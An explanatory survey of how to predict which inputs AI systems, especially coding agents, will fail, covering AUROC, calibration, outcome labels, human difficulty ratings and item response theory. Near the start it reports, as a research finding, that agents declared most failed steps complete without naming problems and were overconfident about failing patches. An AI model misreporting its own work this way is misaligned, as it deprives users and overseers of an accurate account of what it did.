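# Predicting where AI systems will fail, and whether the predictions hold when the systems change

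## What a failure predictor is and how it is scored

A failure predictor is a rule or model that estimates the probability that an AI system will get a particular input wrong. AI systems that do well on average still fail on individual tasks, often with no outward sign. An early warning lets the owner hand the task to a person, pick another system or check the result more carefully. The target system is the AI system whose failures are being predicted. It includes the model, the tools it can call, the retriever that fetches documents for it and the instructions it runs under. A change to any of these can change which inputs fail.

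A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands until it has a patch (a proposed fix). Before paying for any runs, its owner would like to know which bugs on a list the agent will fail to fix. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer in this position who needs to repair a faulty authentication service. Before work starts, she asks a second agent, built on the same model, for the odds of success and gets 72%. A check partway through the run gives 78%. A review of the finished patch gives 92%, and a reviewer told to look for bugs still gives 85%, but the patch fails.

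Reading the tasks might not reveal which ones an agent will fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents on 500 real bug reports, found some tasks that every agent failed even though the fix was simple, because the fix required understanding how the whole program fits together. An agent's closing message is also a poor guide to whether it succeeded. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where agents keep building on their own earlier code, 65% of steps failed, and agents reported 52% of those failed steps as complete without naming any problem.

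Researchers need outcome labels to build a failure predictor or test whether one works. An outcome label is a pass or fail mark obtained by running the target system on an input and checking the result. For coding agents, the check is usually a set of automated tests. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) labels each of its 147,002 recorded runs by applying the agent's final patch and running the test suite. Each label requires a run and describes the system used in that run.

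### When the prediction comes, and what it is about

A prediction made before the run can use only the input, but it avoids running the system on inputs that the predictor rejects. An assessor is a separate model trained on outcome labels to make this kind of prediction. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built one for GPT-3 and a family of Google language models on spreadsheet tasks such as putting dates into a standard format. Each training record held a description of the system, a description of the input and a score of 1 or 0. The assessor was a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees), far smaller than the language models, and it used simple features such as the model's size, the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether the text began with a digit.

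During a run, a predictor can also use the trajectory, the record of the steps the agent has taken so far, and the owner can stop a run that is going badly. After the answer, the predictor has more information to use. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) use a small statistical model to identify doubtful verdicts by a language model on online content. Its inputs are the probabilities behind each verdict and the language model's stated confidence. They send the doubtful cases to human reviewers.

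Kaddour and colleagues tested whether predictions of success improve with more evidence, using 100 programming tasks and agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For all three, estimates made before the run separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch, though the differences are within the noise for 100 tasks. Estimates made halfway through the run were not much help either. Claude's confidence fell as the run went on in 97% of cases, but it fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed. These predictors were prompted agents with no training on outcome labels, so the result applies more to self-assessment than to what a trained predictor could do with the same evidence.

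A failure predictor can also target either the outcome on a single instance or the failure rate over many. The GPT-5.2-Codex agent solved 35% of the 100 tasks. That figure is enough to plan a budget, but it doesn't help decide which bug reports to keep away from the agent. In *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for assessors, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with two imaginary self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other has a better average, but its failures are random. They judge the first system to be safer because its driver knows when to take the wheel.

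### Ranking: AUROC

The most common score for a failure predictor is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Of all possible pairs of one failure and one success, AUROC is the share in which the failure has the higher risk score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) uses this pairwise interpretation to analyse predictors for coding agents.

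Suppose an agent attempts five tasks and fails two. The predictor gave the failures risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the successes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each failure with each success gives six pairs. The failure at 0.9 outranks all three successes, and the failure at 0.4 outranks all but the one at 0.5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Some researchers score confidence in success instead of risk of failure, but reversing both the scores and the labels doesn't change the AUROC.

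The share of correct predictions is a misleading score when failures are rare. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a classifier of handwritten digits that got 1.69% of its test images wrong. A predictor that never raises an alarm would be right on more than 98% of those images but catch none of the errors. Its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

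Because AUROC does not depend on the failure rate, a predictor can score well and still flag many correct answers when failures are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence, the probability that a classifier assigns to its chosen answer, as their risk signal. On the digits it reached an AUROC of 0.97, but precision, the share of alarms that point to real errors, averaged only about 48% across the range from catching few errors to catching all of them.

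AUROC also depends heavily on the test inputs, so a reported score means little unless the reader knows both those inputs and the target system. Zhou and colleagues' spreadsheet assessor reached 0.92. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 492 pairings of a language model with a simple assessor on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Most pairings scored close to 0.5, and the best scored near 0.7.

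### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if, for every probability of failure it assigns, the inputs given that probability fail at that rate. For example, about 30% of the inputs given a 30% risk fail. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions into bins by their stated probability and averaging the gaps between stated and observed failure rates, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

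AUROC does not measure calibration because it uses only the order of the scores. Any rescaling that keeps the order keeps the AUROC, as *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) sets out formally. Five tasks are too few to measure calibration properly, but adding up the risk scores gives the expected number of failures, which is enough to illustrate the difference between ranking and calibration. The table also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the risk score and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower is better, and the score depends on both ranking and calibration.

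| Risk scores on the five tasks | AUROC | Expected failures (actual: 2) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 for the failures; 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the successes | 0.83 | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| The same scores divided by ten | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 for every task | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.24 |

If a predictor's failure probabilities are accurate, dividing them all by ten makes them far too low but leaves the ranking of tasks unchanged. Giving every task the average failure rate produces probabilities that are right on average but don't rank the tasks at all. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that constant predictors in general can be perfectly calibrated and still carry no information about which predictions will be wrong.

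Real systems can also rank well while being poorly calibrated. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%, although no answer could have been right. Ranking by confidence still separated real digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The spreadsheet assessor is a milder case. On the GPT-3 models, it ranked nearly as well as the models' own confidence (0.916 against 0.929), but the miscalibration part of its Brier score was 0.024, roughly five times that of the models' confidence.

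Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how the predictor is used. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that ranking is less useful than calibration in deployment, and this seems right for decisions about cost. Bachar and colleagues estimate that a human review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected mistake. If the reviewer makes no errors, a review is therefore worth its cost only when the chance of a mistake is above about 64%. Nobody can apply that threshold if the predicted probabilities are off by a factor of ten.

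Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking. Kaddour and colleagues took the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers, which on average gave finished patches a 73% chance of success when the true rate was 35%, and fitted a curve that converts the stated probabilities into more realistic ones. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. AUROC was 0.58 before the correction, and a correction that keeps the patches in the same order cannot raise it, so the corrected probabilities still barely distinguish good patches from bad ones. Recalibrating a predictor means correcting its probabilities while keeping its ranking. Changing the ranking requires a refit, which means training the predictor again on new outcome labels.

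### The accuracy-rejection curve

An owner who plans to reject some inputs can use an accuracy-rejection curve to see how much accuracy this would add. The curve plots the target system's accuracy on the remaining inputs against the share rejected, with the riskiest inputs rejected first. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) proposed it for medical classifiers in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*.

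Accuracy on the five tasks above starts at 60%. Rejecting the task at 0.9 raises it to 75%. Rejecting the task at 0.5 as well lowers it to 67%, because that task was a success and the failure at 0.4 remains. Rejecting that failure too raises accuracy to 100%, with two tasks left. An owner who can tolerate 30% errors keeps four of the five tasks, and one who can tolerate 10% keeps two. Dividing all the scores by ten would not change the curve, but a fixed rule such as "reject anything above 0.35" would then reject no tasks instead of three.

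Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this curve to AUROC for ranking pairs of model and assessor, because a score for the assessor alone would put a model that always fails at the top, since it is perfectly predictable. The drawback is that the curve mixes the quality of the predictor with that of the target system. In their results, the best pairs kept a good share of the MMLU-Pro questions at a 20% error tolerance, which is not hard when the strongest model already answers 75% of the questions correctly. At a 10% tolerance, the share dropped sharply and the order of the pairs changed.

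### Early history

Failure prediction is older than language models. Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft applied it to search engines in *Predicting Query Performance* (2002). Their example is a soccer fan who types "World Cup" into a news archive where most World Cup articles are about chess. Their clarity score measures how much the vocabulary of the documents that match a query differs from that of the whole collection. It needed no outcome labels, and its rank correlation with the quality of the results ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 across several test collections. In computer vision, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014), trained a predictor called ALERT on the observed accuracy of existing vision programs, and it flagged difficult images from their appearance alone. They also addressed the objection that anyone who can learn where a system fails could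 have trained a better system. They argued that knowing a program has labelled the regions of an image wrongly does little to identify which of the many other labellings is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed softmax confidence as a baseline for later methods to beat. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, in *Training on the Test Set* (2022), introduced the assessor and proposed that every deployed AI system should have its own. The spreadsheet assessor came the same year and was, to its makers' knowledge, the first for language models.

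### Three views of what an update does

All these scores describe a predictor on one target system at one time, but developers keep changing their systems, and views differ on whether a predictor still works after a change. One view is that failure depends mostly on the task, so a predictor built on the old version should still rank tasks well for the new one, even if the overall failure rate has changed. A second view is that failure depends on the particular system, so the old outcome labels record weaknesses that the new version may not share, and the predictor needs to be refit. The most cautious view is that a changed system must be measured again, because the old records can't show whether failures came from the tasks or from the old system, or how much of the old pattern remains.

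## Labels taken from observed outcomes and labels from human judgement

A failure predictor can learn from outcome labels, which record whether a system succeeded at each task, or from people's judgements of how hard each task is. The choice matters for the dispute over whether predictions hold when a system changes, because outcome labels describe how one version of the system performed, while a human rating is usually about the task alone.

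### Making an outcome label

The first step is to choose inputs that resemble what the system will face in use and produce enough failures to learn from. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve language models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and all twelve answered 143 of them correctly. Those 143 questions cost as much to run as the others but show almost nothing about where these models fail.

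The next step is to run the system with the same tools and instructions it has in normal use, and then grade its answers. Grading against an answer key takes little effort but can be too literal. A plain text comparison would reject "19,000 crore" where the key has "Rs. 19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million). Pall's matching procedure allowed for differences like this, but it still marked 99 answers by one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, as wrong. A judge model, which is a language model that grades answers, accepted 93 of those 99. Judge models also make mistakes. Two of them graded the same 874 answers and agreed on only 80%.

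Judges do better when they can see the true answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had two models try to repair them. A judge that was given a description of the right fix agreed well with human checkers about which repairs worked (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A judge without that description was shown pairs of repairs, only one of which had fixed the error. It preferred the good repair in 81% of pairs from the weaker model but only 55% from the stronger one. These figures aren't directly comparable, because comparing two answers is a different task from checking one, but they support giving the judge the answer. It also helps to use a judge unrelated to the target system, since related models may share mistakes.

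The automated tests that grade code can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real bug reports with tests attached. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the set, drawn from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. A predictor trained on labels from these tests would partly learn which problems have faulty tests.

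### Repeat runs and version records

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose an agent fails a certain task 30% of the time. A single run gives a "pass" label with probability 0.7, and that label is identical to one from a task the agent never fails. Even with ten runs, the standard error of the observed failure rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 0.14, so an observed rate anywhere from near zero to almost 60% would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 84 runs of that task.

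Real agents are about this noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, ten per task for each of twelve set-ups. One agent used the model DeepSWE-preview inside R2E-Gym, a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and working loop). It solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Over five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so five runs would give a mix of passes and failures on 37.4% of tasks. A stronger agent built on Devstral-2 was more consistent, but its results would still be mixed on 27% of tasks.

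Setting the temperature to zero, which in principle makes a model always pick its most probable next token, did not remove the variation between runs. Small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers and groups requests can change a token, and runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Results also vary between runs on tasks other than bug fixing. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted each planning and optimisation problem three times. It solved 18 of the 32 easy problems at least once and 7 all three times. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of models as tools for medical assessment, describes models that were flawless on one run and failed outright on another.

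Failure predictors have to predict results on individual tasks, where the noise is worst. Averages over a whole benchmark are much steadier, because luck on individual tasks partly cancels out. In all of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, the success rate across 500 tasks had a standard deviation of under 2 points from run to run. By their calculations, as summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), it still takes about nine runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

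Noise also limits how well any predictor can score. Suppose half the tasks in a set fail 30% of the time, the other half fail 70% of the time, and a predictor outputs these rates exactly. With single-run labels, 70% of the failures come from the harder half and 70% of the successes from the easier half. The predictor therefore ranks 49% of failure-success pairs correctly and ties on another 42%, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. No predictor that uses only the task could do better on average. A mediocre AUROC may therefore reflect noisy labels as much as a poor predictor, which is a reason to store the count of passes instead of a single verdict.

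Each label also needs a record of the exact model version, scaffold, settings, retriever and grader behind it. A label that names only the model would be nearly useless, because results can change greatly with the scaffold. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in R2E-Gym.

### Adaptive-RAG, an early example

In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained a question classifier on outcome labels. They had three pipelines for answering factual questions: the language model could answer from memory, look up documents once, or alternate between searching and reasoning for several rounds. With FLAN-T5-XL, the smallest of their models, several rounds took almost nine times as long as one look-up, so they wanted to reserve that pipeline for questions that needed it.

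Jeong and colleagues ran all three pipelines on 400 questions from each of six datasets. They labelled each question with the simplest pipeline that answered it correctly: A for memory, B for one look-up and C for several rounds. When all three pipelines failed, the outcomes gave no label, so the researchers in effect relied on human judgement about the task. They labelled the question B if the dataset's makers had designed its questions to need one document, and C if the makers had designed them to need several.

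A small language model then learned to predict the letter from the question alone, and was right 54.5% of the time. It recognised only about 31% of the questions that the system could answer from memory, and sent nearly half of them for an unnecessary look-up. The classifier was still useful. With FLAN-T5-XL, it scored 46.9 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 48.9 for always using several rounds, and took about 40% as long. A perfect classifier would have scored 56.3, so better labels or a better classifier could have raised the score considerably.

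Jeong and colleagues also tried training on outcomes alone. The classifier's accuracy rose to 60.3%, but training on the mixture of labels led to better answers overall. They suggest that the classifier learned nothing from the outcome labels about questions that all three pipelines got wrong. Those questions matter most for predicting failure, so a labelling scheme that drops them would be a poor basis for a failure predictor.

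The letters also depend on the model. Across the six datasets, FLAN-T5-XL answered 16% of the questions correctly from memory and GPT-3.5 answered 44%, so many questions that count as complex for FLAN-T5-XL are simple for GPT-3.5.

### Where human ratings miss

The main argument for outcome labels is that people often misjudge which questions a model will get wrong. Pall's benchmark labels each question easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps it needs. Accuracy fell from easy to medium and again from medium to hard for only 3 of the 12 models. If the labels were unrelated to accuracy, about one model in six, or 2 of the 12, would still show that pattern by chance. There are only 64 hard questions, so noise may have hidden the pattern for some models, but the result is close to what unrelated labels would give.

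The tasks on this benchmark did differ in difficulty, but counting reasoning steps mostly failed to capture the differences. The models largely agreed on which types of question were hard, averaging 67% on numerical questions and 84% on interpreting rules. A non-specialist who took part of the test also did worst on the numerical questions. *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and usage, had a similar problem with its human labels. Median accuracy was 58% on questions labelled easy, 50% on those labelled medium and 54% on those labelled hard.

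Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They used item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that explains each result by the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item. They inferred the difficulty of every question in six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark, and compared it with human-based measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with inferred difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but −0.08 on the harder MATH set. Even expert ratings of school science questions correlated only weakly, though they are closer to a careful person's judgement than crude measures such as question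 length.

People and models can fail on different items. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people solving word puzzles found words such as "data" and "papa", which the models missed more than 92% of the time. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares people and models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the items that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) compares which texts a human translator and four models translated badly. The models' results correlated slightly more with each other (0.15 to 0.22) than with the human's (0.11 to 0.14), but all the correlations were low.

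The best evidence that human expectations of difficulty predict where models fail is in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on five kinds of task. For most of the tasks, they picked a simple feature that tracked what people expect to be hard, such as the number of carries in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. Accuracy fell clearly as this difficulty rose, for almost every model and task. The wide range of difficulty is a likely reason for the contrast with Kordi and colleagues. The additions, for example, ran from 1 to 100 digits, so it was easy to tell which were harder.

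Even so, Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty low enough for models to be reliable. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still get 3,913 plus 92 wrong. GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. The study left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning, so the error rates may not apply to current systems. It does show that human difficulty can predict the trend across many tasks without predicting failures on easy ones.

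People also form expectations about a particular system by watching it work. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to imitate these revisions, and compared the imitated beliefs with the results of eight models.

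For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a cautious user who relies on a model only above 99%, it came last with 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca at 0.392. The gap is narrow and the beliefs are simulated, so the ranking for the cautious user is weak evidence. Individual cases are easier to interpret. In one, participants who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then failed the arithmetic question.

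### Where outcome labels fall short

Outcome labels exist only for tasks that somebody has run and can check. An owner thinking of giving an agent a new kind of work has no outcome labels for it, and open-ended work such as writing a report may have no reliable automatic check. In both cases, a person can at least give an opinion.

An answer labelled as a pass can also be bad. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of software projects to review code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback. Still, for an owner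 who wants usable code, many of those "pass" labels are wrong, and a predictor trained on them would predict success too often.

Outcome labels also go out of date as models improve. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At least 74% of the original "fail" labels would therefore be wrong for the later model. A person's estimate of how much work a task involves doesn't depend on one system in this way. Jung and Jung (2025) argue in *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* that a difficulty measure based on a model's own behaviour confuses the model's limits with the task's complexity. They propose counting the steps in a strong model's worked solution instead, but they ran no experiments, and the results for step counts in Pall's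 work and in Kordi and colleagues' are not encouraging. Jung and Jung also concede that human raters disagree and cannot label millions of examples. Rubrics that rate the specific abilities a task demands are a more structured attempt to describe the task alone.

### Human completion time

The time a person needs for a task has a better record than ratings of how hard it looks. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, inferred task difficulty from model results and checked it against human times. They used a form of item response theory in which the chance that a model succeeds is

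P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%.

Fitting the formula to pass and fail results on several benchmarks gave a difficulty, b, for each task. For a collection of METR tasks, which range from single computer actions to AI research problems, b rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human completion time (R² = 0.81, so the line accounts for 81% of the variation in log time). Each extra unit of difficulty went with about 2.26 times as much human time. If a is 1, a model with a 50% chance of success on one task has a 27% chance on a task one unit harder.

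The wide range of task lengths helps to produce such a close fit. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the predicted times explained much less of the variation (R² = 0.45), although 92.3% of them fell between half and twice the recorded human time. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench challenges that no model had solved, because the formula cannot place them reliably, so this test gives little evidence about the hardest tasks. For the METR tasks, they also reduced repeated trials to one label, counting a model as successful if it passed at least half, so a task that a model fails 30% of the time would usually get the same label as one it never fails.

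A failure predictor would have to predict model results from human completion time, the reverse of what the study does. Still, the strong relationship between the two suggests that human time helps predict which tasks models fail. This may be partly because completion time is closer to an outcome than to an opinion. On Cybench, for example, it is how long people took to solve each challenge.

### What each kind of label can measure

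Outcome labels can measure how often a given version of a system fails a given check. Human ratings can't do that by themselves, because a rating of "hard" doesn't give a probability of failure. Someone has to compare the ratings with outcomes to learn how often the system fails at tasks rated hard, and repeat the comparison when the failure rate changes. But outcome labels from a single system can't show whether a failure came from the difficulty of the task or a weakness of that system, and they measure quality only as well as the grader does.

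Human judgement can cover tasks that nobody has run and faults that no test looks for. It doesn't reliably find failures that seem absurd to a person, such as missing the word "papa". For a new kind of task, completion times or careful ratings are a reasonable way to decide what to try first, and the outcomes of those runs can show how far to trust the times or ratings.

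## The view that failure depends mostly on the task

AI systems tend to fail on the same items. If failure depends mostly on the task, a predictor trained on the outcomes of many systems should also work for a new system without new outcome labels. This would save money, since running one agent through SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026).

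Several studies have found that different models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, and excluding questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data hardly changed the average. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the human figures come from other work on different questions.

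*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, which suggests that models' mistakes are converging as they improve. The measure excludes questions that only one model got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models fail on the same questions. Agreement was also higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so errors depend on the system's origins as well as the task.

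The strongest version of the view is that tasks have the same order of difficulty for all systems, and a better system just succeeds at more of the harder ones.

### The Rasch model

Item response theory can express this view as a formula. The version described earlier, in connection with human completion times, gave each task a difficulty and a sharpness. The Rasch model, the simplest member of the family, gives every task the same sharpness:

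P(success) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose a system has ability 1 and three tasks have difficulties −1, 1 and 3. Subtracting difficulty from ability gives 2, 0 and −2, so the chances of success are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. A better system with ability 2 would have chances of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27. The old system's probabilities are too low for the better system, but the order of the tasks is the same. In the Rasch model the order is the same for any two systems, because a change in ability changes every difference by the same amount.

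As in the earlier version, researchers fit the abilities and difficulties to recorded passes and failures. Only the differences between these values matter, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions.

Whether tasks have the same order of difficulty for all systems is an empirical question, and even a slightly richer model allows the order to differ. Suppose task A has difficulty 0 and a low sharpness of 0.5, perhaps because luck plays a large part in it, and task B has difficulty 1 and a sharpness of 2. A weak system with ability −1 has a 38% chance on A and a 2% chance on B. A strong system with ability 3 has an 82% chance on A and a 98% chance on B. Task B is therefore harder than A for the weak system but easier for the strong one.

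Both models also assume that more ability always helps. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that some failures come from too much of a tendency. In one example, a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average, against $10 and $5 for the others. An overly cautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The paper's formula for the probability of success multiplies a rising sigmoid by a falling one, so success is most likely when the system's tendency lies within a certain band.

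In one set of experiments, researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including attitude to risk and willingness to answer without knowing. Predictions based on both tendencies and abilities were better than predictions based on either alone. The experiments show how an update could change which tasks a system fails without making it more or less capable. They don't show how often tendencies cause failures in ordinary work, because the questions were deliberately easy so that a lack of ability wouldn't hide the effect.

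### Estimating difficulty for tasks nobody has run

The Rasch model can't give a task a difficulty until some system has tried it. Ge and colleagues solve this by learning to predict difficulty from a description of the task, in three steps:

1. They fit the Rasch model to published results from many agents, which gives each task in the training set a difficulty.
2. They turn each task into a list of numbers, or features. A language model either rates the task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy a solution is to check, or converts its text into an embedding (a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text). The best results usually came from using both.
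3. They fit a weighted sum of the features to the difficulties by ridge regression, which looks for weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σ (difficulty − w·f − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here f is a task's list of features. The first part is the squared error of the predicted difficulties, added up over the training tasks. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, a predictor with thousands of features and only a few hundred tasks could fit the training tasks closely and still do badly on new ones. For a new task, the weighted sum gives a predicted difficulty, which goes into the Rasch formula along with the agent's ability. (A further version splits ability into one part for the model and one for the scaffold, to cover new combinations of the two.)

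Ge and colleagues tested this on four coding benchmarks, hiding a fifth of the tasks at a time. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, GSO (where the agent must make a program run faster), and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (a set of command-line tasks). The table shows AUROC on the hidden tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate only | Ratings of the problem statement | All features | Difficulty fitted to the actual results |
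|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The last column is an upper bound for this approach. It comes from a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including those it is then used to predict, which inflates its score. It is still some of the best evidence for the view, because one number per agent and one per task were enough to reproduce most of the pattern of successes and failures. On SWE-bench Verified, the task features closed a little over half of the gap between the baseline and this upper bound. On the other benchmarks, they closed 30% to 41%.

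The baseline in the first column uses no information about the task. It gives an agent the same chance of success on every task, so it would score 0.5 on any single agent. It reaches 0.72 because the AUROC pools many agents, and ranking a strong agent's success above a weak agent's failure counts as correct. The 0.841 therefore reflects both telling strong agents from weak ones and telling hard tasks from easy ones. The first doesn't help an owner with only one agent, so 0.841 isn't an estimate of the score that owner would get.

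The features also draw on information that an owner may not have. The full set uses the problem statement, the state of the code, and the benchmark's tests and reference solution, but someone with a new bug report has no reference solution. With the problem statement alone, AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.755 from embeddings and 0.786 from ratings. On GSO, ratings of the problem statement did no better than the baseline, probably because it is hard to tell from a request to make code faster how difficult that will be.

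Ge and colleagues then trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth. Depending on the features, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.72 to 0.74 on GSO, with upper bounds of about 0.91. They describe these predictions as a coarse first estimate. Misjudging the new tasks explains only part of the drop, because the baselines also fell, to 0.571 and 0.637. The agents' abilities had to be estimated from other benchmarks, and success at fixing bugs is an imperfect guide to success at speeding up code. The improvement over the baseline was slightly larger than in the first experiment, but this baseline was cruder because it left out the scaffold.

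### Rating what a task demands

Difficulty scores estimated from test results depend on which systems took the test, so they can change when new systems are added. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to avoid this by describing the tasks themselves. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses GPT-4o to rate each item from 0 to 5 on 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person.

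Each demand has a written rubric with examples for every level. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B, some B are C" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could meet the demand at each step up the scale. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with a consensus of five human raters, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The human raters were among the paper's authors, so outsiders using the rubrics might agree less.

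Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them, from the very weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. For each model, they trained a random forest as an assessor, which used the 19 numbers for an item to predict whether the model would succeed. They compared it with two assessors that used the text of the question: the language model Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict success, and a random forest that used word embeddings. The table gives AUROC, with expected calibration error in brackets, both averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

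| Test items | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.805 (0.032) |
| Wholly new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.740 (0.047) |
| Wholly new benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.692 (0.121) | 0.480 (0.114) |

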